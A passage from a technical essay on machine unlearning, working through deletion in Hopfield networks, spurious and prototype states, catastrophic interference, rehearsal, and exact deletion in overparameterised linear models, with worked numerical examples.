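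Similar patterns also make it harder to know when to stop subtracting. The deleted pattern's score on T should match its score in a model retrained without it, which is not zero when the retained memories resemble the deleted one. A network that stored pattern 2 but never pattern 1 gives pattern 1 a score of c², or 0.36, because much of pattern 1 is also in pattern 2. Subtracting until pattern 1 scores zero therefore leaves it with a strength of −0.36. Driving a language model down to chance on a forget set could overshoot in the same way, if what it is supposed to keep would allow it to do better than chance.

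### When the exact term is unknown

All this assumes a perfect copy of the pattern. If 5% of the copy's bits are wrong, its overlap with the true pattern is 0.9. Subtracting it then leaves the true pattern with a score of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost as large a trace as removing only four-fifths of the term would leave. It also gives the faulty copy, which the network never stored, a score of −0.19.

Not knowing the memory's strength is less serious, because it can be measured. In the model of *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory*, the weights steadily decay, and the network strengthens an old memory whenever it reactivates it. A memory's current strength depends on this history, so nobody can work it out from the pattern alone. If the patterns are unrelated and the network has 1,000 units and a load of 0.05, T gives the strength to within about 0.01, and subtracting the memory at the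 measured strength leaves a remainder no larger than the noise.

Under other learning rules, knowing a pattern's strength is not enough to delete it cleanly. *Local learning rules to attenuate forgetting in neural networks* (Deistler, Sorbaro and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that moves each weight a small fraction of the way towards the value the new pattern calls for. With a fraction of 0.01, each update adds a little of the new pattern and shrinks everything already in the weights by 1%. We could still subtract what is left of a pattern's own term, but the patterns stored before it would stay 1% weaker than if the network had never learned it. To correct this, we would need to know which part of each weight is older than the deleted pattern. Deistler and colleagues also test rules that protect old memories by changing large weights less. A pattern's contribution to each weight then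 depends on that weight's earlier value, so the overall contribution is no longer a multiple of the Hebb term.

Limiting the size of the weights, as Hopfield suggested, has a similar effect. Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, studies a network that applies the Hebb rule but stops each weight at a fixed bound. Pushing a weight further outwards once it is at the bound has no effect, so a pattern's contribution depends on the patterns that came before it, and later patterns gradually erase it. Lepre shows that each weight is the sum of two parts. The first has one term for each pattern, which fades as the pattern ages. The second has a huge number of tiny terms, each built from the product of three or more patterns. By Lepre's formulas, these mixed terms make up about 16% of the variance of the weights. Subtracting a pattern's own term leaves every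 mixed term that involves it.

This network also shows that ordinary forgetting can be a partial deletion. Old memories become unrecallable because their signal fades, while the noise is the same for patterns of every age. With the best choice of bound, the network can recall a pattern until about 0.04N newer ones have arrived. According to Lepre's formula, the pattern then still has 54% of its original strength. In a network of 1,000 units, recall lasts for about 40 newer patterns, but T would still detect the pattern at three standard deviations after roughly 340.

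Gradient descent differs even more from the Hebb rule, because it doesn't store each training example as a separate term in the weights. How much an example changes the weights depends on the network's errors at that moment, and later training builds on that change, so nobody has a record of what to subtract.

### Memories kept in separate slots

Deletion is simple again if each memory is stored separately, as in the dense associative memory that compares its state with every stored pattern. Removing one pattern from its list leaves the rest exactly as they would have been without it, however similar the patterns are. The pattern itself has to be removed, since reducing its influence leaves it stored. *Modeling Reconsolidation in Kernel Associative Memory* describes a network with ten stored images, in which gradually lowering one image's scaling factor brought its recall to almost zero over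 1,000 random inputs. Only the factor had changed, so raising it again would presumably bring the image back.

A memory of this kind usually stores features that an encoder network has computed from raw inputs. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached a slot memory to an image network that predicts people's age group or facial attributes from photographs. Each slot held the average features of one person's photographs. To forget someone, they removed that person's slot. But the image network had also been trained on those photographs, and Fan and colleagues state that removing the slot does not remove what the network's weights learned from them. They therefore trained the whole system a little further after each removal.

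The results differed between datasets. On one dataset of faces, after the system forgot five people, it scored 50.5 on their photographs, close to the retrained model's 50.1 and well below the original model's 69.3. On a dataset of family photographs, it scored 82.0, much closer to the original model's 86.2 than to the retrained model's 50.9. Yet an attack designed to detect whether particular photographs had been in the training data did hardly better than chance on that same system, with an AUROC of 0.52.

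The 31-point gap suggests that the encoder still held much information about the forgotten people, but the further training may have kept the score high, because it included one new, correctly labelled photograph of each of them. Fan and colleagues also did not test removing the slots without further training, so their figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

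## Spurious states: memories nobody stored

A Hopfield network trained with the Hebb rule has stable states that match none of its stored patterns. These spurious states have no term of their own in the weights, so nobody can delete one by subtracting its term. The simplest are mirror images of the stored patterns, which are stable because flipping every unit of a state leaves its energy unchanged. Others combine several stored patterns. These could matter for unlearning because a combination might preserve part of a deleted pattern.

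### A mixture of three patterns

Barra, Beccaria and Fachechi (2018), in *A relativistic extension of Hopfield neural networks via the mechanical analogy*, give the simplest example of a mixture:

Sᵢ = sign(ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³)

In the mixture, each unit takes the state it has in at least two of the three patterns. The mixture differs from pattern 1 only where patterns 2 and 3 both differ from it, which is on a quarter of the units if the patterns are random. It agrees with pattern 1 on the other three quarters, so their overlap is ¾ − ¼ = ½. The mixture has the same overlap with patterns 2 and 3.

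Apart from crosstalk from any other patterns, the field on each unit is therefore

hᵢ = ½(ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³)

This always has the same sign as Sᵢ, so no unit flips and the mixture is stable. Its margin is 1.5 on the quarter of the units where all three patterns agree and only 0.5 on the rest, while a stored pattern has an average margin of 1. Crosstalk therefore destroys mixtures before stored patterns. Solving the equations of Amit and colleagues for this mixture instead of a single pattern gives a limit of about 0.03 patterns per unit, compared with 0.138 for the stored patterns. A network of 1,000 units loses these mixtures once it holds more than about 30 patterns, though other kinds of spurious state remain.

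Below that limit, mixtures far outnumber memories. Reversing the sign of any of the three patterns in a mixture gives another mixture, so each trio produces eight, counting mirror images. Ten stored patterns form 120 trios and therefore 960 mixtures, not counting mixtures of five or more patterns.

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer offer an analogy in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983). If a network stores "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", where grey resembles black and white equally, it can recall "Walter, grey". Two of the three memories contain Walter, while black and white cancel out and leave grey. This memory is false but plausible, because it follows the correlations among the true memories.

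Exact deletion removes these mixtures automatically. Subtracting pattern 1's term changes the field in the mixture to ½(ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³), which is zero wherever patterns 2 and 3 disagree. The mixture matched pattern 1 on those units, which are half of the total, and now only crosstalk acts on them. The mixture is no longer stable, as must be the case, since the network is now identical to one that never stored pattern 1.

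### Unlearning to improve recall

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer had noticed that random starting states led to some memories much more often than to others. They tried to even this out with a procedure they called unlearning. It starts the network in a random state, lets it settle into a stable state S, and then makes a small change to every weight:

Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ − (ε/N) Sᵢ Sⱼ

This is the Hebb rule with its sign reversed and a small strength ε, which they set to 0.01. They repeated the procedure many times without checking whether S was a true memory or a spurious one.

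They tested it on 32 units storing five memories. Before unlearning, the easiest memory to reach attracted about three times as many random starts as the hardest. Unlearning reduced that ratio to 1.4 and also made the network end up in spurious states less often. The researchers attribute the lower ratio to the energy landscape, where deep valleys tend to be wide, so more random starts end in them and unlearning raises them more often. Two simpler changes, limiting the size of the weights and adding a threshold, did not work as well, presumably because they do not depend on which states are easy to reach.

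A network with only three stored patterns shows one reason why unlearning harms spurious states most, which the energy argument does not explain. The network has four mixtures, not counting mirror images. Subtracting all four with a total strength of 0.5 each lowers the margins of both the mixtures and the true patterns by 0.5. This destabilises the mixtures, whose weakest margins were 0.5, but leaves the true patterns with a margin of 0.5. Subtracting twice as much would destabilise the true patterns too. Hopfield and colleagues warned that too much unlearning would destroy the stored memories.

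In the same issue of *Nature*, *The function of dream sleep* (Crick and Mitchison, 1983) proposed that the brain does something similar during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. "We dream in order to forget," Crick and Mitchison wrote. They argued that a network holding too many superimposed memories may produce bizarre associations or give the same few responses whatever the input. In REM sleep, the brain is largely cut off from its usual inputs and outputs while the brain stem stimulates it more or less at random. They hypothesized that the brain then weakens the connections behind whatever activity this stimulation produces.

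Crick and Mitchison cited as evidence that newborns may spend eight hours a day in REM sleep, and that animals deprived of it usually have more on later nights. These findings suggest that REM sleep has an important function, but not that the function is forgetting. They also repeated the simulations and confirmed the general conclusions, which shows that the mechanism can work in a small, idealised network.

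Unlike machine unlearning, this kind of unlearning aims to improve recall of all the stored memories. It has no forget set, because the network's own dynamics determine what to subtract. Evidence that it improves a network therefore doesn't show whether a developer can remove a chosen fact without damage.

### How much unlearning is too much

An early follow-up, *Unlearning Increases the Storage Capacity of Content Addressable Memories*, found that unlearning substantially increases how much a network can store. Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023), in *Eigenvector dreaming*, put the limit at about 0.59 patterns per unit. In networks of 400 units, they tracked the smallest margin of any bit in any stored pattern as unlearning progressed. When the number of patterns per unit was below the limit, this margin began negative, rose above zero, peaked and then turned negative again. While it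 was positive, every stored pattern was perfectly stable. The networks were best at repairing damaged patterns when the margin had just reached zero, so continuing to unlearn until the peak made the memories more stable but harder to recover from badly damaged copies.

The eigenvectors of the weight matrix help explain this. Those with the largest eigenvalues are directions in which the stored patterns happen to reinforce each other. Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues found that unlearning mainly reduces these largest eigenvalues and barely changes most of the eigenvectors. As a result, the network holds different combinations of its patterns with more even strength.

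A related rule makes the process easier to calculate. Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018), in *Dreaming neural networks*, recount that Plakhov and Semenov skipped the settling step and subtracted the average product of the fields in random states:

Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ − ε⟨hᵢhⱼ⟩

For random states, this average equals the corresponding entry of J². A direction's factor λ therefore falls by ελ² at each step, so large factors shrink fastest. If the steps are small and add up to a dose t, the factor ends at λ/(1 + λt). For example, a dose of 10 reduces factors of 1.5 and 0.6 to about 0.094 and 0.086, so the first goes from 2.5 times the second to only 9% larger.

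With a large enough dose, the weights become proportional to the pseudo-inverse matrix

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μν ξᵢ^μ (C⁻¹)_μν ξⱼ^ν

where C lists the overlaps between all pairs of patterns. Its inverse cancels the crosstalk exactly, so the field in each stored pattern is the pattern itself, however similar the patterns are. This works for up to N patterns, a capacity of 1, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. It cannot work for more, because N independent patterns already span every direction the network has.

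But the dose that evens out the factors also shrinks them all towards zero, and small weights make recall vulnerable to random disturbances. Fachechi and colleagues compensate by multiplying the weights by 1 + t. They calculated a capacity of about 0.4 at a dose of 1 and 0.8 at a dose of 5. For very large doses, their calculation gives 1.07, which is above the true maximum. They attribute the excess to an approximation called replica symmetry, which assumes, roughly, that if copies of the network settle independently, every pair will be equally similar.

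Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, rely on the same approximation. In the version of unlearning they study, the network subtracts ε times the correlations between its units when random noise dominates their behaviour. They approximate the resulting weights as

J′ = J − ε(I − γJ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a small γ means a lot of noise. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, they estimate a capacity of 0.272, about twice that of the Hebb rule. The formula for the correlations is reliable only when γ is small, and replica symmetry breaks down at very low noise, where they calculated the capacity, so the true figure may differ. Their simulations, with up to 5,000 units, matched the theory reasonably well while recall was good. But each run started in the stored pattern itself, so it tested whether the pattern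 was stable and not whether the network could repair a damaged copy. The estimated capacity was also very sensitive to the settings. It reached about 0.4 at best, and only a narrow range of combinations of ε and γ came close.

These procedures make a chosen pattern harder to delete afterwards. In the earlier example of two patterns with an overlap of 0.6, storing both with the pseudo-inverse rule gives pattern 2 a margin of 1 on every unit. Subtracting pattern 1's Hebb term then lowers that margin to 0.4 on the 800 units the patterns share. Under the Hebb rule, the same subtraction was exact, and it took overshooting to a strength of −1 to do this much damage. The pseudo-inverse rule has already corrected for the overlap between the patterns, so subtracting all of pattern 1 also removes some of the support for pattern 2. An exact deletion would remove only the part of pattern 1 that pattern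 2 does not share, so it depends on what the network should keep.

### When a mixture becomes a generalisation

Mixtures of unrelated patterns are errors, but a mixture of similar patterns can be useful. Suppose a network of 1,000 units stores 20 examples of one prototype, but not the prototype itself. Each example is the prototype with a random 10% of its units flipped, so it has an overlap of 0.8 with the prototype and about 0.64 with any other example. The network also stores 30 unrelated patterns. The figures for this network are illustrative and assume the Hebb rule.

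Even three examples give a good estimate of the prototype. Their mixture is wrong on a unit only if at least two of them flipped it, which happens on 2.8% of units. The mixture therefore agrees with the prototype on about 97% of units, while each example agrees on only 90%. With 20 examples, the majority value is almost certain to be right on every unit, and the prototype becomes a stable state.

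*Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) derives how strongly a set of examples supports its prototype. If n examples are copies of the prototype with each unit flipped with probability p, they give the prototype an average margin of n(1 − 2p)². For 20 examples and p = 0.1, that is 20 × 0.64 = 12.8, while crosstalk from the 30 unrelated patterns has a standard deviation of only 0.17.

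The examples are not stable. On the 100 or so units where an example differs from the prototype, its own term contributes 1 to the margin, but the other 19 examples together contribute −9.7 on average. A network that starts in an example therefore flips almost all of these units and settles in the prototype. It cannot recall what made each example distinctive, even before anyone deletes a memory.

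Simulations confirm that prototypes can take over in this way. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski stored examples of a single prototype in a network of 250 units, along with up to 1,000 unrelated patterns. Given enough examples, the prototype still became the state the network recalled most often. The same researchers later stored 2,000 examples of 20 prototypes in 256 units (*Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, 2025). They call prototypes "technically spurious" but useful. Simple classifiers could distinguish prototypes from other spurious states by their margins alone, even in networks the classifiers had not been trained on. Someone who has only the weights may therefore be able to find a prototype without seeing an example of it.

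Whether a network forms prototypes also depends on how it learns. The pseudo-inverse rule gives every example its own stable state, which *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues, 2026) describes as a form of overfitting. The paper recounts that stopping the unlearning procedure at the right moment removes mixtures of unrelated examples but keeps mixtures of related ones. *Regularization, early-stopping and dreaming* (2023) proves that the amount of unlearning corresponds to the strength of regularisation, a standard penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely.

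Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues propose a rule that corrects for the expected average similarity between examples rather than their exact overlaps. With four examples per prototype, their networks formed several kinds of state that were closer to the prototype than to any example. One kind aligned mainly with three of the examples, with the fourth as an outlier. So a network can generalise in a way that depends little on a particular example, even while that example is still stored.

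### When a surviving prototype counts as a trace

Deleting one of the 20 examples exactly lowers the prototype's average margin only from 12.8 to 12.2, so the prototype remains stable. It agrees with the deleted example on 90% of units, and a network started in a damaged copy of that example will return the prototype. Someone who knows only the prototype cannot tell which units were flipped in the deleted example, and so still lacks about 470 of the 1,000 bits needed to specify the example.

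Deleting more examples weakens this inference slowly. The table shows how closely the network's recalled state matches a deleted example for different numbers of remaining related examples.

| Related examples left | State the network recalls | Agreement with a deleted example |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | The prototype | 90% |
| 3 | The mixture of the three | 88% |
| 1 | The remaining example | 82% |
| 0 | No related state | 50% (chance) |

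All of this agreement comes from what the retained examples have in common with the deleted ones, not from a residual trace. A network that had never stored the deleted examples would have the same weights and recall the same states. Similarly, a medical model retrained without one patient's record may still predict much of what that record contained from the records of similar patients.

A test for traces must therefore compare the deleted example with new examples of the same prototype that the network never stored. After an exact deletion, both score about 7.8 on the familiarity test T, only because they resemble the remaining examples.

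Similarity can also hide a real trace. Suppose the deletion leaves the example with a strength of 0.2. This raises its score by 0.2, but scores for new examples vary with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so the trace doesn't stand out from normal variation. For an unrelated pattern, the same residue stood out by 20 standard deviations. A tester can find the trace by multiplying the prototype by its overlap with the example, subtracting the result from the example, and applying T to the remainder. The trace then stands out by about nine standard deviations, because the remainder contains only what distinguishes the example from its relatives.

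If the forget set contains all 20 examples, a surviving prototype is a trace, because a network trained only on the 30 unrelated patterns would have no such state. Exact deletion would remove the prototype, but removing only 95% of each example would not. A single pattern left at a strength of 0.05 would be far too weak to recall, but the 20 remainders add up because the examples have so much in common. Together they support the prototype with a strength of 20 × 0.05 × 0.64 = 0.64. Recall at this load requires about 0.53, so the network can still recall the prototype with only one or two wrong bits.

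If the goal is to make a network unable to do something, it can be a failure for the network to infer a prototype from the remaining examples, even when the inference is legitimate. Suppose the examples are 20 papers describing variants of a dangerous technique, and the prototype is the technique itself. Even if 17 of the papers were deleted exactly, the network would still learn most of the technique from the other three.

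## Catastrophic interference: why new training damages old knowledge

The Hebb rule adds each new pattern to the weights regardless of the effect on the others. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce error, but only on the examples in the current training data. If the old examples are no longer included, nothing in the loss penalizes overwriting what the network learned from them. In the late 1980s, psychologists testing neural networks as models of human memory discovered how much this matters.

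### Learning the twos and losing the ones

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught simple addition to a network with 28 input units, 24 output units and 50 hidden units between them. It learned by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a network with several layers. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1 until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that contain a 2. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the sums containing a 1 fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the second set, and to 30% after two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), it had dropped to 1% within ten rounds of training on the second set and to zero by the fifteenth.

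Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set. The average number of ones sums answered correctly fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos sums and to 2.8 after five. Networks with 13 or 25 hidden units gave similar results.

The two sets of sums have very similar input patterns. Each digit switches on three neighbouring input units, and consecutive digits share two of them. The plus sign switches on one unit, so 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share six of their seven active units but need different answers.

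Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similar losses in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. New items quickly displaced even well-learned old ones. The networks could also become worse at distinguishing items from training from new ones as they learned more. French's 1999 review describes an extreme case in which a network learns to reproduce so many patterns that it can reproduce almost anything, including patterns it has never been trained on, so reproducing a pattern well is no longer evidence that it was in the training data.

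### Overlapping representations

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, points out that one new item can disrupt everything a network has learned, even when the network is far below capacity, and calls this "crosstalk with a vengeance".

French attributes catastrophic interference to overlap between the hidden-layer activations that different inputs produce. To measure the overlap of two inputs, French takes the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averages the results. For example, the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Backpropagation changes the weights leaving a unit in proportion to that unit's activation, so new training mostly disturbs old items that rely on the same active units.

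French's remedy, activation sharpening, makes each input use fewer hidden units. At each step, it moves the activations of the k most active units a fraction of the way towards 1 and those of the others the same fraction of the way towards 0, then adjusts the incoming weights to match. French tested it on a network with eight hidden units, which learned eleven associations and then one more. Relearning one of the original eleven took an average of 330 training cycles without sharpening, 81 when k was 1 and 53 when k was 2. The benefit almost disappeared when k was 4. French suggests choosing the smallest k that allows a different set of active units for each input. With eight hidden units, there are eight possible sets when k is 1 and 28 when k is 2, which fits the result that 2 worked best for twelve associations.

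Reducing overlap between representations also makes a network generalise less well. A lookup table has no overlap and so no interference, but it cannot give an output for an input it does not contain. French argued that sharpening must lose some of the information a network uses to generalise, but did not measure the loss. The 1999 review reports that later work on sparse hidden representations found poorer generalisation to new examples.

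### Unlearning is also new training

For small steps, a short calculation makes French's explanation more precise. Suppose the training program takes one step to reduce a loss ℓ, which changes the weights by −η∇ℓ. Let f(x) be some output of the network on another input x, such as the score it gives the right answer. To first order (that is, ignoring terms in η²), this output changes by

Δf(x) ≈ −η ∇f(x) · ∇ℓ

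The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, so a weight contributes only if it affects both the new loss and the output on x.

The formula applies to any loss. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, ℓ was the error on the twos and x was one of the ones. For gradient ascent, ℓ is −L(forget), so the loss on x changes by +η ∇L(x) · ∇L(forget). To first order, an ascent step therefore raises the loss on x by as much as ordinary training on the forget text would have lowered it. For example, if training on a virology paper would make a model better at immunology, unlearning that paper by gradient ascent will make it worse.

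In the network's last layer, the dot product splits into two parts:

∇L(x) · ∇L(forget) = [h(x) · h(forget)] × [δ(x) · δ(forget)]

Here h is the list of activations entering the layer, and δ is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each output score. The overlap in h, which is close to what French measured, controls how strongly training on one input affects the other. If activations are never negative, the overlap in δ determines whether that effect is helpful or harmful.

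Experiments show that both matter. Hetherington and Seidenberg took a network that could pronounce 2,897 English words and trained it 20 times on PINT alone. Its error on TINT rose, because the words look alike but have different vowel sounds. By the formula, a small ascent step on PINT would have improved TINT. In *Neural networks with a self-refreshing memory*, Ans and Rousset gave networks pairs of numbers, teaching some to add them normally and others to pick the larger digit in each position. They then trained all the networks on addition in base eight. The networks that had first learned ordinary addition forgot less, although the inputs were the same.

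The size of the damage can be calculated for a network that answers yes-or-no questions using a single score, w · h, where w is the network's weights and h is the question's activations, which are fixed and have length 1. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Every question starts with a score of 5 or −5, so the network gives each correct answer a probability of 99.3%. Gradient ascent on one question whose answer is "yes" lowers its score, and every other score falls by that amount times the overlap between the two questions' activations. The table shows the probability of the correct answer to other questions as the probability for the forgotten question falls.

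| Other question | Overlap | Before unlearning | Forgotten answer at 50% | Forgotten answer at 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, answer "yes" | 0.6 | 99.3% | 88% | 27% |
| Near, answer "no" | 0.6 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Distant, answer "yes" | 0.02 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Gradient ascent does most of its damage quickly, after the network has already lost the answer. The gradient is proportional to one minus the answer's probability, so it is tiny at first and close to full strength later. With small steps, lowering that probability from 99.3% to 50% takes about 25 times as many steps as lowering it from 50% to 0.7%. Unlike training on the twos, which slows down as the network learns them, gradient ascent speeds up as it succeeds, so stopping slightly late can do a lot of harm.

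Distant questions are safe in this example only because their overlap is small. In French's ordinary networks, activations were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. In a large layer, two unrelated patterns like this have an overlap of about 0.75 (on a scale where identical patterns score 1), because no negative values cancel the positive ones. If each pattern instead uses two of eight units, chosen at random, the average overlap is 0.25. So how far damage spreads beyond the subject of the forget set depends partly on how the network represents everything else.

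The formula becomes unreliable when the weights move far, because both gradients change along the way. French's review suggests that "weight cliffs" exist, where even a small move destroys earlier learning. The review cites indirect evidence, an experiment in which tiny changes to a small network's starting weights could greatly alter how long training took.

### Rehearsal, and the retain set as rehearsal

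The simplest remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with new examples. Hetherington and Seidenberg introduced the twos, threes, fours and fives gradually while phasing out earlier sums. These occasional reminders were enough for the network to still get 91% of the ones right after 35 passes without any ones, during which it practised other sums 2,730 times.

Training on a retain set during unlearning is a form of rehearsal, in which a network keeps training on old material so that it doesn't forget it. Gradient difference does this by adding the retain-set loss, L(retain), to the training loss. Rehearsal mainly repairs damage and does little to prevent it, because a well-trained network has a gradient close to zero on material it already knows. The retain set therefore hardly affects the first steps, and it starts to pull the weights back only when performance on the retained examples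 has begun to suffer.

Ans and Rousset object that rehearsal requires permanent access to everything the network has learned. Pseudorehearsal, which Robins proposed in 1995, avoids this by feeding the network random inputs and recording its outputs. These made-up pairs approximate what the network has learned, and the training program mixes them with the new examples. Ans and Rousset passed each random input back through the network several times before recording a pair. They report that this greatly reduced interference on a task where ordinary pseudorehearsal still left a lot. They also note that spurious states can replace the made-up pairs in Hopfield-type networks.

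Like pseudorehearsal, RMU takes its targets from the original network, but it rehearses real text. Full pseudorehearsal would be awkward for unlearning because its samples would cover everything the network knows, including what it is supposed to forget.

Another family of methods makes important weights harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss on the new task. θᵢ* is the old value of a weight, λ sets the penalty's strength, and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient on old examples, which estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. *Using noise to compute error surfaces in connectionist networks* links this approach to pseudorehearsal. Its method uses random inputs to estimate how the error on old material would rise as the weights move, then adds that estimate to the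 error on the new material.

All these methods directly protect only the knowledge they sample. A retain set contains particular documents, pseudorehearsal depends on which random inputs the program tries, and a weight's importance is an average over particular examples. Other knowledge benefits only if it has enough in common with something in the sample.

Rehearsal can increase the damage to questions outside the retain set. In the yes-or-no network, suppose the retain set contains one question, R, which has an overlap of 0.6 with the forgotten question. Another question, X, has the same overlap with the forgotten question but none with R, and all three answers are "yes". Keeping R's score at 5 means adding some of R's activations back into the weights. This also raises the forgotten question's score, so gradient ascent has to subtract more of the forgotten question's activations to bring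 that score down to −5, which lowers X's score further. X's score falls by 9.4, instead of 6 without rehearsal, and the probability of its correct answer ends at 1% instead of 27%. A test on R would show no damage. If X instead had an overlap of 0.8 with R, its score would fall by only 1.9 and the probability would end at 96%.

This conflict between retaining and forgetting may explain why Li and colleagues' biology retain set hindered unlearning, even though a retain set so similar to the forget set protects the related knowledge most at risk of damage.

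Pretraining on vast amounts of text may make language models less prone to interference than these small networks when they learn new facts. French's review reports that interference disappeared in networks first trained on random samples from a highly regular domain, apparently because new items then resembled what the networks had already learned. Pretraining is less likely to help with gradient ascent, which trains a model to contradict what it has learned. Only measurements on language models can show how much damage results.

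### Why easy forgetting does not mean easy cleaning

A network can stop giving correct answers without losing the information behind them. McCloskey and Cohen measured the network's answers, so its failure on 16 old sums after training on 16 new ones doesn't show that a developer can remove knowledge by training a network on something else.

Suppose the yes-or-no network has been trained on ten facts, and gives the five "yes" facts a score of 5 and the five "no" facts a score of −5. New training that overlaps equally with all ten lowers every score by 8, to −3 and −13. The network now answers "no" to everything, so its accuracy on the "yes" facts drops from 100% to zero. The scores still separate the two groups, and adding 8 to each would make all ten answers correct again. Retraining on a few of the facts would undo much of the shift for the others too, which is one way spontaneous recovery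 can occur.

In the addition network, some of the old weights do not change. None of the twos in Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication has 1 as its first digit, and one input unit is active in these sums only when the first digit is 1. That unit is off throughout training on the twos, so backpropagation leaves its 50 outgoing weights exactly as they were after training on the ones, even while the number of correct answers falls from 16 to 2.8.

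To test whether information survived, Hetherington and Seidenberg retrained their networks on the ones together with the threes, which were new. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes. This alone is weak evidence, because performance on the threes was similar over the first five passes. But over the first 25, the networks made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, while networks that learned both sets from scratch showed no such difference. This advantage, which psychologists call savings, is a residual trace. A network trained only on the twos, which corresponds to the retrained model in unlearning, would have been an even better comparison.

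Interference can also destroy information. French's review reports that later work found cases where relearning was not quick. It also describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8 seconds. When the delay returned to 40 seconds, they adapted no faster than they had to the first change, which suggests that little of the original learning remained. A drop in performance therefore does not show how much of the old learning remains, if any.

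Interference is a poor way to remove a capability, because the damage depends on what overlaps with the new material, not on what the developer wants to remove. It can also undo unlearning. If a network has only learned to suppress an answer, later training on another subject can damage that learned suppression, just as training on the twos damaged the ones.

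## When a clean deletion exists

Networks keep many memories in the same weights, and training one of them away can disturb the others. It is tempting to conclude that removal must always either damage a network or leave something behind. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The forgotten material and the retained knowledge share weights.
2. Any change to those weights that alters the network's output on the forgotten material also alters its output on something it should keep.
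3. Altering the output on anything else is damage.
4. A change that avoids such damage leaves information about the forgotten material in the weights.

Exact deletion from a Hopfield network showed that the first premise is not enough on its own. But that deletion relied on each memory having a known term in the weights. A linear model trained by gradient descent has no such terms, and the other three premises can still fail in it.

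### Sparing the retained inputs

A linear model's output is the dot product of its weights and its input, y = w·x. Adding a change Δ to the weights changes the output on an input x by Δ·x. To change the output on a forget input f without changing it on any retained input, we need a Δ for which Δ·f is not zero but Δ·x is zero for every retained x.

Such a change exists exactly when f lies outside the span of the retained inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. If f is inside the span, say f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, then Δ·f = 2(Δ·x₁) + 3(Δ·x₂), which is zero whenever the two retained outputs stay the same. If f is outside the span, it has a nonzero part r perpendicular to every retained input. The change Δ = −r/‖r‖² lowers the output on f by 1 and leaves every retained output unchanged.

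This works even if f is almost identical to a retained input. If the retained input is (1, 0) and the forget input is (0.995, 0.1), then r is (0, 0.1) and the change is (0, −10). An ordinary gradient step that lowered the forget output by 1 would also lower the retained output by 0.995.

But the change is ten times as long as the ordinary step, and it affects every unlisted input. It lowers the output by 7 on an unlisted neighbour at (0.7, 0.7), while the ordinary step lowers it by 0.77.

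For random inputs, the size of the change depends on the load, which here is the number of retained inputs divided by the number of weights. If every input has length 1, the squared length of r is about 1 − load, so the change has length about 1/√(1 − load). That is 1.4 at a load of 0.5 and 10 at a load of 0.99. In a model with 1,000 weights, these changes would typically shift the output on an unlisted random input by 0.045 and 0.32. At full load, the retained inputs span every dimension, so any change that affects the forget input also affects at least one retained input.

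### Matching the retrained model

Whether the drop of 7 on the neighbour is damage depends on what a retrained model would output there. Suppose the training data gave the retained input an output of 1 and the forget input an output of 1.995. The only weights that fit both are (1, 10). Without the forget input, any weights of the form (1, b) fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest, (1, 0), because each step adds a multiple of a training input.

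Changing the weights by (0, −10) turns the first model into exactly the second, which was retrained without the forgotten item. The neighbour's output falls from 7.7 to 0.7, as in the retrained model. Those 7 units were the forgotten item's influence on its neighbour, so a correct deletion should remove them. The deletion also leaves no trace, since the two models' weights are identical.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, proved that this works for any linear model that fits its training data perfectly. They define the target as the smallest weights that fit the retained data. Of all the weight changes perpendicular to the retained inputs, the one that leaves the smallest weights reaches this target exactly.

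For other networks, they replace each retained input with the gradient of the network's output on it, and look for weight changes perpendicular to all these gradients. The gradients shift as the weights change, so the method is generally only approximate. With suitable limits on the change, they still get an exact result for networks made of several linear layers. For a two-layer network with nonlinear units, they prove only that the edited network still fits the retained data and needs no more active units than there are retained examples. They describe this network as showing no trace of the larger dataset, but its active units keep incoming weights learned partly from the forget set.

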